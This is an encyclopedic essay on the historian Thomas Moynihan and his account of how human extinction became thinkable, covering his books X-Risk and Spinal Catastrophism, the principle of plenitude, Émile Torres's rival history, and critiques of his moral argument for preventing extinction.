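# Thomas Moynihan, historian of the idea of human extinction

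## From an Oxford doctorate to Cambridge

Thomas Moynihan is a British historian of ideas who studies how people came to believe that humanity could go extinct. He took his doctorate at Oriel College, Oxford, and is now a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). His best-known book is *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020). In 2019 he published a much odder book, about the human backbone, and in 2026 a short history of the idea that the future could go more than one way.

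An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse that people survive but civilisation never recovers from. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in the early 2000s. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Hear This Idea's write-up of a podcast interview, quotes a shorter definition by Bostrom's colleague Toby Ord, who describes these as risks that "threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential". Ord's rough personal estimate of the total risk over the next hundred years is about one in six, nearly all of it from human activity. He puts the combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural hazards at about one in 10,000.

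Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the far future is a central moral priority of the present. The usual argument for it is that, if humanity lasts, most of the people who will ever live are still unborn, so a disaster that ended the species would prevent all of those lives as well as killing its immediate victims. A person can worry about existential risk without accepting any of this, since everybody alive today would die too. Moynihan has slowly come to accept longtermism.

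The history of ideas, or intellectual history, is the study of how concepts and background assumptions arise, change and disappear. In 2020 Moynihan told the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus that his own version mixes the history of science, cultural history and the history of philosophy. He often looks for assumptions that nobody at the time defended, because nobody doubted them. In *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared such assumptions to a skeleton, which people rarely think about but could do nothing without. He also said in the interview that the field is at the edge of most history departments.

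### How he reached the subject

Moynihan first studied English, when his teachers still held deconstruction in high regard. Deconstruction, associated with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, is a way of reading that looks for places where a text undermines its own claims. Together with Michel Foucault's work, it encouraged students to distrust objectivity, grand narratives and any talk of progress. Speaking to Hear This Idea, Moynihan looked back on this attitude as a "very immodest totalisation of modesty". "Instead of being taught Quine, I was taught Derrida," he told 80,000 Hours. W. V. Quine, an American logician, stands here for the analytic tradition, which prizes explicit argument.

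Moynihan's training made the Enlightenment a natural target, and he began reading its thinkers in order to criticise it. Immanuel Kant, whom he found "far more coherent than Foucault", won him over first. Analytic philosophy came next and changed his idea of intellectual freedom. He had learned to see rules and constraints as arbitrary and to be thrown off, but he now decided that rigour lets a person think more.

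He also became convinced that people had made real gains in moral insight. One of his examples is the English theologian William Paley, who argued around 1800 that mosquitoes and mice are good because they keep up the number of sentient creatures where there are no humans. Hardly anyone would say so now, and Moynihan counts the change as progress. A Foucauldian would answer that every age thinks its opinions are better than those of the age before. Moynihan conceded to 80,000 Hours that his kind of history can turn into a "triumphalist narrative".

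Moynihan moved from English to history and looked for neglected cases of progress. He found many books on apocalypse and judgement day but, as he told Hear This Idea, no history of human extinction. He told Anti-Apocalyptus that he began following the topic in 2012, which is close to when he says he broke with deconstruction.

The larger change came later, when Moynihan adopted consequentialism (the view that outcomes decide whether an act is right) and with it longtermism. His early interest in extinction had been Kantian, a matter of duty. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked him whether there was a risk in studying a movement he also supported. Moynihan replied that he had not always been a convert, and he thought this history might give him a tiny bit of protection against bias. That seems fair for his choice of subject, which he made for other reasons, but less so for *X-Risk*.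 When he had just finished that book, he told Anti-Apocalyptus that the goal was to introduce a wider public to the ideas behind longtermism.

### The doctoral thesis

During these years at Oriel, Moynihan wrote his thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019). Its alternative title is "Existential risk and the entrance of the future perfect into science". The future perfect is the tense of "will have been", and presumably Moynihan chose it because a living person can use it to speak of humanity as already over.

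Moynihan asks why scientists had recently begun to study human extinction as a serious field. Part of the answer is that in the eighteenth century, geology, the study of populations and the mathematics of risk made it possible to reason about extinction. Moynihan argues that people also had to stop believing that justice and value are built into the cosmos, a claim he later repeated in *X-Risk*.

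Wiblin says in the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview that Moynihan completed the doctorate in 2018, but the thesis is dated 2019 and was deposited in Oxford's archive on 4 June that year. Moynihan also gives 2019 in a short podcast biography, which Podchaser reproduces. The gap may just be the usual delay between finishing a thesis and depositing it, but 2019 is the better-attested year.

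### *Spinal Catastrophism*

In the same period Moynihan wrote a book that hardly looks like the work of the same person. *Spinal Catastrophism* (2019) appeared in December with Urbanomic, a British publisher and arts organisation. Urbanomic wants philosophers, scientists and artists to borrow from one another without submitting to what it calls "the norms of academic thinking". Its journal *Collapse* printed all three side by side. Moynihan's book belongs to its Mono series, which Urbanomic reserves for "emerging contemporary thinkers". (Biographies of Moynihan often name MIT Press as his publisher, because MIT Press has distributed Urbanomic's books.)

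The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) invented the book's chief authority, Professor Daniel Charles Barker. The CCRU was a group around the philosopher Nick Land at Warwick University in the 1990s, and its members wrote theory in the form of fiction. Moynihan writes about Barker as if he were real. In Urbanomic's excerpt *TH1. Barker Spoke*, he says that Barker was born in 1952, held a chair in "Anorganic Semiotics", coined the phrase "Spinal Catastrophism" in 1992 and disappeared after the millennium, amid rumours of exile on an island in the Sunda Strait. Many of Barker's papers have supposedly vanished, so Moynihan presents his account as a reconstruction from scraps.

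The conceit extends to the footnotes. Erkan (2019), in *Unveiling Thomas Moynihan's Spinal Catastrophism*, identifies a cited Barker article, from a 1992 issue of *Plutonics*, as fictitious. Readers have to work this out for themselves. Lau (2021), who came to the book as a scholar of the health humanities with scoliosis, introduces Barker simply as a thinker of the late twentieth century. The book mattered to Lau for reasons unconnected with Land or the CCRU. He found it exhilarating that a curved spine could be a place to do theory from, and wrote that he could "ache my way toward theory".

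Behind the conceit, Moynihan argues that human anatomy is the outcome of accidents in natural history. Each accident left traces, so a body is a kind of record of what happened to its ancestors. As he writes in Urbanomic's excerpt *C1. A Giga-Annum of Genealogy*, "for a nature with a history, an anatomy is just a memory". The spine is as old a part of that record as the brain, and it also bears the marks of a recent upheaval, the move to walking upright, which left a heavy head balanced on top of it. If all this is so, then psychological suffering is fundamentally a disorder of the spine.

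The CCRU's Barker had already made the point about posture in an interview, which Xenogothic's *Spinal Catastropism* reprints in part. He calls the upright stance a "frozen calamity" and blames it for most human neuroses. He adds that his own troubles all turned out to be forms of back pain, and traces them to an evolutionary upheaval some five hundred million years ago.

Some of the science behind this was once respectable. A number of nineteenth-century physiologists held the theory of organic memory, which treated heredity as a form of memory in which living matter retains what happens to it and passes the impression on. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel added the doctrine of recapitulation, which held that an embryo repeats the evolutionary history of its species as it grows, so that a human being passes through something like a fish stage in the womb. Together, the two theories implied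 that every adult carries traces of ancient events in the body. Early psychoanalysts drew on these ideas, and Sándor Ferenczi looked for the sources of modern symptoms in the remote evolutionary past.

Moynihan traces this lineage further back, to German idealism and Romantic *Naturphilosophie*, a philosophy that treated mind and nature as stages of a single process. Lorenz Oken, one of its practitioners, called the skull "a bloom of spine". Moynihan also traces the lineage forward to the novelist J. G. Ballard, whom he presents in Urbanomic's excerpt *TH2. Ballardian Kinesics* as Barker's foremost forerunner.

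He also collects many curiosities, including the idea, once popularised by palaeontologists, that dinosaurs had a second brain at the rear, and "railway spine", which Victorian doctors diagnosed in train-crash survivors who had no visible injury. Erkan describes how Moynihan takes the seventeenth-century geologist Nicolaus Steno's laws for reading layers of rock and applies them to the vertebrae, treating levels of the back as strata of the past.

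None of this is sound biology. Bodies do not inherit memories of ancient disasters, and embryos do not replay the adult forms of their ancestors. Even Barker grants that Haeckel's thesis is "widely discredited", though he thinks biologists overreacted by rejecting all of it. The historical claim is more interesting and harder to judge. Moynihan asks whether it can be a coincidence that so many thinkers connected the spine, memory and the deep past. To some extent it can, because a scholar who searches two centuries of philosophy, medicine and science fiction for references to the spine will find many. The line from Romantic philosophy through organic memory to psychoanalysis seems better supported than the rest, because there a historian can check who had read whom.

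Woodard (2021), reviewing the book for the journal *PULSE*, called it "an utterly stimulating adventure in Naturphilosophie". He was unsure whether it was theory-fiction, meaning philosophy that works through invented people and documents, or a scholarly study that includes theory-fiction among its materials. He also expected readers to ask what anyone can do with it.

Woodard's one outright complaint is that Moynihan barely mentions race. The book draws heavily on eighteenth-century biology and geology, and people in the following century used such ideas to rank human beings, partly by measuring skulls. Woodard connects this omission to a deeper difficulty. If thought is only a product of nature, with no standpoint outside it, it is hard to say on what grounds anyone may reject a false or vicious theory of nature. He notes that many people escape this problem by appealing to "normativity",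 treating the rules of good reasoning as something no natural history of the mind can explain away. He includes himself among those who have to face the problem, and he doesn't claim to have solved it. The objection is a good one, because a history built out of discarded sciences has to explain why people discarded them.

Erkan was warmer, and thought the book was political beneath what the review calls its "cheeky fatalism". On this reading, Moynihan keeps the dangers facing the planet in mind throughout, and the gloom is partly a performance. Erkan is inconsistent about the genre, first warning readers against comparing the book to theory-fiction and later calling Moynihan a theory-fiction "trickster". The review is most useful on the last chapter, where Moynihan discusses Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German pessimist who thought that existence ought to end. Hartmann argued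 that if humanity died out, nature might produce another creature like it, so a proper ending would have to remove the possibility of nervous systems everywhere.

*Spinal Catastrophism* comes closest to the thesis in that chapter. In both, Moynihan examines what people thought would follow if humanity vanished, and geology does much to unsettle older beliefs. But their methods differ a good deal. In the thesis, he treats the possibility of extinction as a truth that earlier people had failed to see, and he cites sources that a reader can look up. In *Spinal Catastrophism*, he presents discredited theories without qualifying them and mixes invented citations with real ones.

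The two also give opposite accounts of reasoning. In the thesis, people reason their way to an uncomfortable truth about themselves, whereas for Barker thinking is closer to a symptom of an old injury. Barker's view sounds very much like the suspicious style of history that Moynihan says he had given up years earlier, and it is a little surprising that he was writing it in 2019. Perhaps his conclusions had changed faster than his tastes. The abstract of the thesis, with its "increasingly distal and severe futurities", is not much like Quine's writing either.

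### Posts and affiliations

After his doctorate, Moynihan worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research centre that Bostrom led until it closed in 2024. His funding came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which, according to Open Philanthropy, provides services and support to university research groups working to reduce existential risks. He was at FHI by 2020, when he spoke to Anti-Apocalyptus. His biography for Metacast's *Episode 49* (February 2021) still places him there and also lists him as a visiting research associate in history at St Benet's Hall, a small Oxford college.

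He has also been affiliated with the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which the philosopher William MacAskill founded in 2018 within the Centre for Effective Altruism. It worked on longtermism and global catastrophic risks. The foundation closed in 2024, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, and has no connection with Moynihan's later posts. Forethought Research, which MacAskill also co-founded, is a separate organisation.

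Moynihan moved his main affiliation to Cambridge some time between the 2021 interviews and May 2025. Sources differ on his title there. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, and The New Centre's *Thomas Moynihan*, an undated biography, describe him as a visiting researcher at CSER. CSER's own page, *Thomas Moynihan*, lists him as a "Research Affiliate" and is presumably the most reliable source for his title. Big Think's *Thomas Moynihan*, which looks like one of the more recent biographies, gives the same title. The publisher's page for *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (2026) gives only "Cambridge University" after his name. Titles of this kind usually mean a loose attachment to a centre rather than a lectureship.

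Big Think also lists Moynihan as an affiliate researcher at Antikythera, a think tank directed by the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton. Antikythera started in 2022 and is based at the Berggruen Institute, a non-profit. It studies "planetary computation", roughly the philosophical and political meaning of computing on a global scale.

Moynihan has worked near a number of better-known people, but he is the sole author of all three books. Iain Hamilton Grant, a British philosopher known for his work on Romantic philosophy of nature, is credited only with the foreword to *Spinal Catastrophism*. Robin Mackay, now Maya B. Kronic, was more involved in presenting the book to the public. Kronic is the founder and editor of Urbanomic and had belonged to the CCRU, the group that invented Barker. Xenogothic reported that she discussed the book with Moynihan at its launch, an evening at the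 New Cross House. Shaun Lewin joined an Urbanomic podcast about it at Plymouth station to talk about railway spines. The Berkeley initiative provided funding. Wiblin interviewed Moynihan and told his listeners that *X-Risk* was "an amazing book". Bostrom and Ord worked at the same institute as Moynihan, and they appear in his history as two of the people who shaped the modern idea of existential risk.

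## Why human extinction was once unthinkable

In *X-Risk*, Moynihan argues that human extinction is a modern idea, and that people could not have conceived of it before roughly the eighteenth century. The book grew out of his thesis, and he made the same case more briefly in *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), an article for the journal *Futures*. By extinction he means that the species disappears forever, to no purpose, while the rest of the universe continues. Earlier writers imagined floods, fires and plagues, some of which killed everybody, but according to Moynihan they always expected humanity to live on in another form or to come back.

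Moynihan thinks people failed to conceive of human extinction mostly because of an assumption called the principle of plenitude. He thinks religion, the more obvious explanation, leaves too much out, because ancient atheists and materialists missed the idea too, as he told 80,000 Hours.

### The principle of plenitude

The historian Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). In its plainest form, it holds that whatever can happen will happen. A stronger form adds that it will happen reliably and repeatedly. The strongest form holds that everything that can happen is happening now and always will be.

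People today usually call something possible if it involves no contradiction, even if it never happens. An only child, for example, could have had a sister. For someone who takes plenitude for granted, "possible" means "sometimes happens", so anything that never happens is impossible. Moynihan suspects that this older view is more natural, because it requires only experience, while the modern definition took some difficult logic to work out.

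His main example is Aristotle, who wrote in *De Caelo* that "anything then which always exists is absolutely imperishable". Moynihan reads the reasoning roughly as follows. Time has no beginning, so every real possibility has already occurred. If species could vanish forever, they would have done so by now, but the world is full of species, so they cannot. Likewise, humans exist now, so they are among the things that sometimes exist, and they will exist again, however long the gap.

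The simplest form of plenitude, in which everything possible happens at least once, doesn't rule out permanent extinction. If permanent extinction is possible, it would even be certain to happen. It is ruled out if everything possible must keep recurring, because a species can disappear for ever only once. The argument also requires an infinite past, because in a world with a beginning there may not yet have been time for everything to happen.

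Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that scholars who have studied the question barely dispute that plenitude was the main way of thinking about possibility until the late Middle Ages. He cited Jaakko Hintikka, who pioneered the history of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. That claim is too confident, at least about Aristotle. Lovejoy himself thought that Aristotle had rejected plenitude, and in *On Interpretation* Aristotle says that a cloak could be cut up even if it wears out first. A defender can reply that a cloak is an individual thing while the principle concerns kinds of thing, and Moynihan's argument about species needs only the claim about kinds.

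Belief in plenitude limited people's hopes as well as their fears, because if everything achievable has already been achieved, nobody can do better than some earlier age. Aristotle thought that people had developed each art and science and lost it again, "not once nor twice nor occasionally but infinitely often", as quoted by Hear This Idea. Machiavelli noticed that his contemporaries were discovering new things, which is odd if time is eternal. He continued to believe that it is, and concluded that something must keep cutting progress short.

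Christians replaced the cycles with a single line from creation to judgement, which should have been a problem for plenitude, but they reached much the same conclusion by a different argument. They reasoned that God had made the world as good as it could be, so its total goodness could not change, and any local loss only seemed like a loss when viewed apart from the whole. Moynihan first called this outlook "indestructible value". Ord pointed out to him that the name describes only half of the outlook, because people also thought that nobody could add to the total, and Moynihan has since tried "invariable value" instead.

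Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC, is a test case for whether religion was the real obstacle to the idea of human extinction, because he was a materialist. In passages of *De rerum natura* that sound very modern, he writes that the world is ageing and will one day fall apart, and that some kinds of creature no longer exist, though he describes them as monsters that were never viable. But he also writes that nothing in nature is one of a kind, so there can be "no final instance of a dying kind", and that other worlds must have their own peoples and wild beasts. This view doesn't require providence, only a universe that keeps producing the same sorts of thing. Moynihan concludes that materialism may be necessary for the modern idea of human extinction but is not sufficient.

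Moynihan calls passages like the ones about the ageing world "false friends". He borrows the term from linguistics, where it describes words that look alike in two languages but mean different things, such as the English "gift" and the German *Gift*, which means poison.

### Four phases

Theologians supplied the logic that plenitude lacked. They disliked Aristotle's picture of a world that had to be the way it is, because it left God no freedom to make a different one. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline he adapted from the book, Moynihan credits the Persian theologian al-Ghazālī, around 1100, with describing possibilities by their logical coherence. Some two centuries later, William of Ockham and others were imagining a world without human minds, though they were sure God would never make one.

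By about 1300 a few people could describe a world without minds, but nobody worried about it. The timeline divides the whole history into four phases.

| Phase | Dates | What people mostly assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Indestructible value | Prehistory to the 1600s | Value is part of the cosmos, and whatever perishes returns in time |
| Cosmic nonchalance | 1600s to 1800s | Planets can perish, but humanlike beings live on others or will appear again |
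| Cosmic loneliness | 1800s to 1950 | Much of the universe may be lifeless; human extinction would be irreversible but is a remote prospect |
| Astronomical value | Since 1950 | Extinction is a pressing danger, and survival could greatly affect how much value the universe ever holds |

In Moynihan's account, the Copernican revolution led to cosmic nonchalance by extending the idea of plenitude to other worlds. This shift is the least expected, because historians have often treated the revolution as a blow to human self-esteem, and it might have been expected to end plenitude too. The reasoning was that if the stars are suns, they presumably have planets, and the planets presumably have people. The French naturalist Buffon asked in the mid-1700s whether it was not "more worthy" to suppose rational beings everywhere than to leave the universe a desert. The astronomer Halley thought the Earth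 was hollow and might have inhabitants inside. With so many people elsewhere, philosophers could say outright that the end of the Earth wouldn't matter.

### Fossils, populations and comets

Moynihan gives three sciences most of the credit for ending this confidence, beginning with geology. Many people had taken fossils for minerals that resembled animals. Once naturalists accepted that fossils were remains, they had to explain why some shells matched no living animal. Around 1700, John Ray supposed that the animals lived in some unexplored part of the sea. That explanation was more reasonable for molluscs than for mammoths, although Thomas Jefferson was still confident in the 1790s that mammoths roamed the American interior. In that decade, the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the large bones from Siberia and the Americas with those of living animals and showed that they did not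 match. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

Even then, people could hope that a species that had died out would return. In an essay for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Moynihan shows how long that hope lasted. In the late seventeenth century Robert Hooke accepted that some species were "quite lost", and he also imagined a learned civilisation before the last great upheaval. Halley thought that catastrophes had emptied the Earth several times, with a new creation after each. By 1750 the surgeon Claude-Nicholas Le Cat had published a similar theory, but left it unclear whether humans would return after the next collapse. When a shocked reviewer pressed him, he joked that enough bones already lay buried to interest the inhabitants of the new world, "if there be any". As late as the nineteenth century Charles Lyell, a leading geologist, wrote that "the iguanodon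 might reappear in the woods". He admitted only in the late 1850s, in his notebooks, that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals".

Geologists also found that there had been a time before life, which seems to me the more damaging discovery. Aristotle's argument depends on an endless past in which everything has already happened. If intelligence on Earth is recent, Earth has had no such past from which to infer what must return. People could still defend plenitude by appealing to other planets, as many did until the late 1800s.

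The study of populations began with people who needed to price annuities. In the late 1600s they looked for patterns in records of births and deaths, and came to see that a population has regularities of its own. In *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science*, Moynihan argues that this produced a new unit that could die. Montesquieu's *Persian Letters* (1721) includes a calculation that the world's population has been shrinking since antiquity, and that the Earth will be an uninhabited desert within ten centuries. He was wrong about the trend, but he treated the end of humanity as something that could be calculated. Linnaeus then included humans in his classification of animals, and in 1754 David Hume wrote that the species would die out like any other. Demography made extinction easier to picture, but it didn't rule out humanity's eventual return, so it seems to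 have done less than geology to undermine the idea of plenitude.

Probability theory let people estimate the risk of a comet hitting the Earth. In 1773 the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande calculated that a comet whose path crossed the Earth's had only a 1 in 76,000 chance of hitting it. Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that some people were already suggesting ways to deflect comets. In 1810 Wilhelm Olbers, a German astronomer, estimated that a comet strikes the Earth about once every 220 million years. At that rate the chance of an impact in any one century is about 1 in 2.2 million, but the chance of at least one in 220 million years is about 63 per cent. Pierre-Simon Laplace had written in 1796 that a small risk of collision accumulates over long periods, but he remained confident that civilisation would re-emerge afterwards.

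These estimates rest on known orbits and numbers of comets, but a disaster with no precedent has no frequency to count. Moynihan asks the reader to imagine an urn with unknown numbers of white and black balls, where drawing a black one kills everybody. Nobody has ever drawn a black ball, but the urn may still contain one. Reasoning about this risk requires treating probability as a degree of belief, and Thomas Bayes's theorem, published in 1763, gives the rule for revising such beliefs as evidence comes in. The black ball represents a real possibility that has never come about, which a believer in plenitude would say cannot exist. Bayes was working on an abstruse academic problem, and his work became important for thinking about extinction only much later.

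Moynihan doesn't think that evidence alone could have made human extinction thinkable. People also had to stop treating their sense of what would be fitting as a guide to what exists. For example, calling an empty planet a waste is a value judgement, not evidence that planets are inhabited. He gives Immanuel Kant much of the credit for making this separation of facts from values explicit in 1781. In the same book, Kant says he would bet everything he owned that one of the visible planets has inhabitants. This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because in calling it a bet Kant accepts that the planets might be empty.

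### Mary Shelley and Charles Darwin

Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) is Moynihan's best example of the new idea in literature. A plague spreads in the late twenty-first century, and governments' plans to contain it fail one after another until a single man is left. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville had already written about a last man in 1805, and in Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) the whole living world freezes along with humanity. Moynihan values Shelley's novel because the animals and plants survive. Most of its first two volumes concern the characters' private lives, and humanity ends without any cosmic spectacle.

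Moynihan thinks that early evolutionary thinking delayed the growth of concern about human extinction. Darwin, who published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, believed that species die out gradually, about as fast as new ones appear, and mostly because better-adapted descendants replace them. He took apparent mass extinctions for gaps in the fossil record. A species as successful as ours therefore seemed unlikely to disappear without descendants, and many Victorians assumed that those descendants would be morally better too. They worried more about degeneration into something less worthy than about extinction. In the decades around 1900, some biologists also held that each species has a built-in youth, maturity and old age. This theory, called orthogenesis, encouraged fatalism about how long humanity could last.

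Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, gives Darwin a very different role. He argues that no book did more than the *Origin* to change how the nineteenth-century English-speaking world thought about human extinction. In Harper's account, by presenting extinction as ordinary and slow, Darwin turned it into a long-term risk that people could foresee and plan against. Harper is persuasive that the *Origin* brought the subject to more people. But many of the writers he quotes feared that the wrong people were having too many children, which is the worry about degeneration that Moynihan describes.

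Two world wars weakened the belief in progress, and nuclear weapons made extinction a question of policy. After 1950, searches for extraterrestrial intelligence found nothing, and biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould denied that evolution had to produce anything like us. The final phase in Moynihan's account combines these developments. If the surrounding universe is empty, humanity's survival may enormously affect how much of value the universe ever contains.

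### The evidence

Moynihan claims that earlier people could not have thought of extinction, which is much stronger than claiming that they didn't. A lack of surviving writing about extinction is poor evidence for this, because most human thoughts left no trace and, as Wiblin pointed out to him, women and slaves wrote almost none of the ancient works that survive. Moynihan also reads the Greeks in translation. He attributes plenitude to people who never stated it, arguing that anyone without a logical concept of possibility must have held it tacitly.

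This makes the theory hard to disprove. Authors who state plenitude support it, those who say nothing are consistent with it, and those who seem to contradict it may be false friends. The label is fair for Lucretius, because the contrary lines are in the same poem. It would be harder to defend for an author whose work survives only in fragments.

Moynihan's answer draws on the Signor-Lipps effect in palaeontology. Because the fossil record is incomplete, the earliest or latest known fossil of a species is very unlikely to be the first or last of its kind. Likewise, he accepts that he will probably never find the first appearance of most ideas, but he thinks the overall shape of the record is clear enough. That seems right for the broad trend, but his dates are mostly upper limits, since somebody probably had each thought before the first person whose writing about it survives.

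Moynihan has also said what would refute him. When someone asked the biologist J. B. S. Haldane what would shake his confidence in evolution, Haldane answered "a Precambrian rabbit", a fossil mammal in rocks far too old for one. Moynihan's equivalent would be a writer from 300 BC with anything as insightful or detailed to say about humanity's future as Toby Ord. He conceded that this demands a lot of a counterexample, and I think it demands too much to be much of a test. Nobody would expect to find such a writer even if the Greeks had often discussed permanent extinction. A fairer test would be to look for one ancient author who says clearly that humans will die out, that they will never return, and that the world will go on without them.

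Such an author might be more likely to turn up outside Europe. Moynihan kept *X-Risk* mostly to the Western tradition because he could find less scholarship in English on the others. He has since noticed a passage in the *Bhagavad Gita* that resembles plenitude. Aztec mythology is a harder case for him, because the Aztecs believed that they lived under the fifth and final sun, and on some readings nothing comes after it. But they also thought that human sacrifice kept the cosmos going, so their universe would not carry on, indifferent, after humanity had gone. Moynihan says that he has found no earlier tradition with all the elements of the modern idea together. That is a demanding standard for an ancient text, which makes his thesis somewhat harder to refute. He has advised listeners to distrust intellectual history about as much as they distrust moral philosophy.

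### Émile Torres's rival history

The philosopher Émile P. Torres has written the main alternative account, *Human Extinction* (2024), which runs from the Presocratics to contemporary work on existential risk. Torres agrees with Moynihan about a good deal. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Torres describes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who thought that floods periodically wipe out humanity and that it always re-emerges. Torres calls this extinction in the "weak" sense and reserves the "strong" sense for a permanent end. Moynihan would say much the same about Xenophanes. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), Torres renames the two senses "demographic" and "terminal" extinction, and adds "final" extinction, in which humanity also leaves no worthy successors.

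Torres and Moynihan disagree about what happened next. Torres argues that Christianity made even temporary extinction unthinkable, because each person had an immortal soul and God's plan required humanity to be there at the end. On this account, strong extinction became conceivable only in the nineteenth century, as Christianity lost influence among educated people. Then, in the 1850s, physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Sun would burn out and the Earth freeze. Torres considers this the first scientifically credible way humanity could end, and dismisses earlier fears of comets as "hardly more than hand-waving". Moynihan treats the comet calculations as a milestone and the heat death of the universe as too distant to have changed much.

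They also differ slightly on when nuclear weapons changed thinking about extinction. Moynihan emphasizes Hiroshima in 1945 in his timeline. Torres argues that most people at first saw atomic bombs as bigger weapons for destroying cities, and that fear of extinction spread only after the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, which scattered radioactive particles around the world.

The two histories are not opposites. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) lists four reasons why the idea of human extinction is so recent: scientists doubted that any species could die out until Cuvier, people set humans apart from nature until Darwin, religion dominated thinking about humanity's fate, and the second law of thermodynamics was long the only means of extinction scientists agreed on. It refers readers to Moynihan's article in *Futures* for more on all four.

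Much of the remaining disagreement between Torres and Moynihan comes from asking different questions. Torres studies "existential moods", the assumptions about extinction that a whole culture shares, and the nineteenth century is a sensible starting point for those. Moynihan looks for when anyone could first form the idea. The eighteenth century is a better answer to that question, because Baron d'Holbach wrote in the 1770s that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would irreversibly disappear with it. This is extinction in Torres's strong sense, described about eighty years before the second law of thermodynamics. Moynihan can also explain why pagans and materialists believed that humanity would always return, which the influence of Christianity can't explain. But Torres better explains why d'Holbach's idea took so long to become common.

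## What Moynihan thinks the discovery demands

Moynihan wrote *X-Risk* to change what people do as well as what they know. He thinks the discovery that humanity could go extinct may prove to be the centrepiece of modernity, and that anyone who understands human extinction has a duty to help prevent it. A reader could accept his history of the idea and still reject this duty.

His moral argument starts from a contrast with religious endings. An apocalypse "secures a sense of an ending", while extinction "anticipates the ending of sense". On Judgement Day, God separates the good from the wicked and the purpose of history becomes clear. Many medieval Christians looked forward to it and expected it soon. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that one chronicle of the world from the 1400s had four blank pages at the end for readers to fill in with the rest of history. If humanity goes extinct, wrongs stay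 unrighted and nobody learns what history was for. Moynihan calls apocalypse "conciliatory" and extinction "inconsolable" in the book's first chapter, which a reader transcribed in *My notes on a very rational end of the world*.

He therefore counts the two ideas among his "false friends", along with the modern-sounding passages in Lucretius. When an interviewer asked him in 2020 what relation religious apocalypse has to existential risk, he answered, "To be blunt, none." He was replying to the common objection that people have always predicted the end of the world and today's researchers are only the latest to do it. Moynihan answers that the earlier prophets were predicting something else, and that they didn't try to find out when their predictions were wrong, as forecasters do.

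This argument works against anyone who thinks the two ideas are the same, but less well against someone who suspects that the same habits of mind produce both. For example, people like to believe that they live at the decisive moment, and secular researchers can be as prone to this as religious believers. Moynihan agreed with Wiblin that this bias is common, but he thinks there are now good arguments that the present is unusually important, a question that only evidence about the risks themselves can settle.

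"None" is also too strong. Moynihan told Wiblin that existential risk is "absolutely incompatible" with the wider claims of religion. Wiblin replied that he knew believers who worry about it much as he does, because they think God gave people free will and may not step in to save them. Moynihan then recalled meeting such people too, and quoted Milton's description of humans as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Extinction seems to conflict with the belief in a guaranteed happy ending, which not every believer holds.

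### The imperative behind all imperatives

Moynihan calls the duty to prevent extinction "the imperative behind all imperatives". In premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ethical action requires ethical agents, beings who can follow a moral argument and act on it.
2. Nature will not uphold morality if those agents disappear.
3. They can disappear irreversibly, and nobody knows of any others.
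4. So the first duty of ethical agents is to make sure that beings like them continue to exist.

Moynihan compares older moral outlooks to classical mechanics, which is still correct within its domain but forms part of a wider theory. People who held those outlooks took the existence of ethical agents for granted, and he thinks nobody can do so now.

This view draws on two of Kant's ideas. The first is that rational beings bind themselves to moral laws rather than finding them in nature. Moynihan put the Enlightenment's insight more loosely on FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, as the idea that "value is something made". If people make value, they are also responsible for sustaining it. The second is Kant's definition of enlightenment as humanity's emergence from its self-imposed immaturity. In Moynihan's version, a species matures when it stops trusting the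 universe to protect what it cares about. He sees the idea of apocalypse as part of that immaturity because it "coddles us with certainty".

He finds the same image in the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described the present as a technological adolescence, and in Bostrom's phrase "technological maturity". But Bostrom means having as much safety from risk as possible, and as much energy capture and economic output as physics allows. A tyranny could have all of that, and Kant would probably not have called it mature. Some readers also thought Moynihan was calling the present generation mature and everybody before it childish. He told 80,000 Hours that he should have stressed how early in the process humanity is, at perhaps eleven or twelve years old.

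The last step is the doubtful one, because people have no general duty to bring about the preconditions of their duties. For example, they ought to keep their promises, which they can do only if they have made some, but it doesn't follow that they ought to make promises. Morality as a whole might likewise require any agents who exist to be honest and kind, without requiring that agents exist.

Moynihan could reply that some duties aim at a result. Someone who wants animals to suffer less has a reason to want agents around who can reduce that suffering. This preserves part of the argument, but it makes survival matter only for what it achieves. A person who expects humanity to cause more suffering than it prevents could start from the same duty and reach the opposite conclusion. Moynihan discusses such pessimists in a chapter on "omnicide", together with people who think that concern for human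 survival exaggerates humanity's importance.

A generation that freely decides to have no children is a better test of Moynihan's argument than most disasters are. A war or plague that ended humanity would kill billions of people, which is already bad on nearly every moral view. Under Moynihan's imperative, that generation's decision is wrong, but the need for agents does not by itself explain why.

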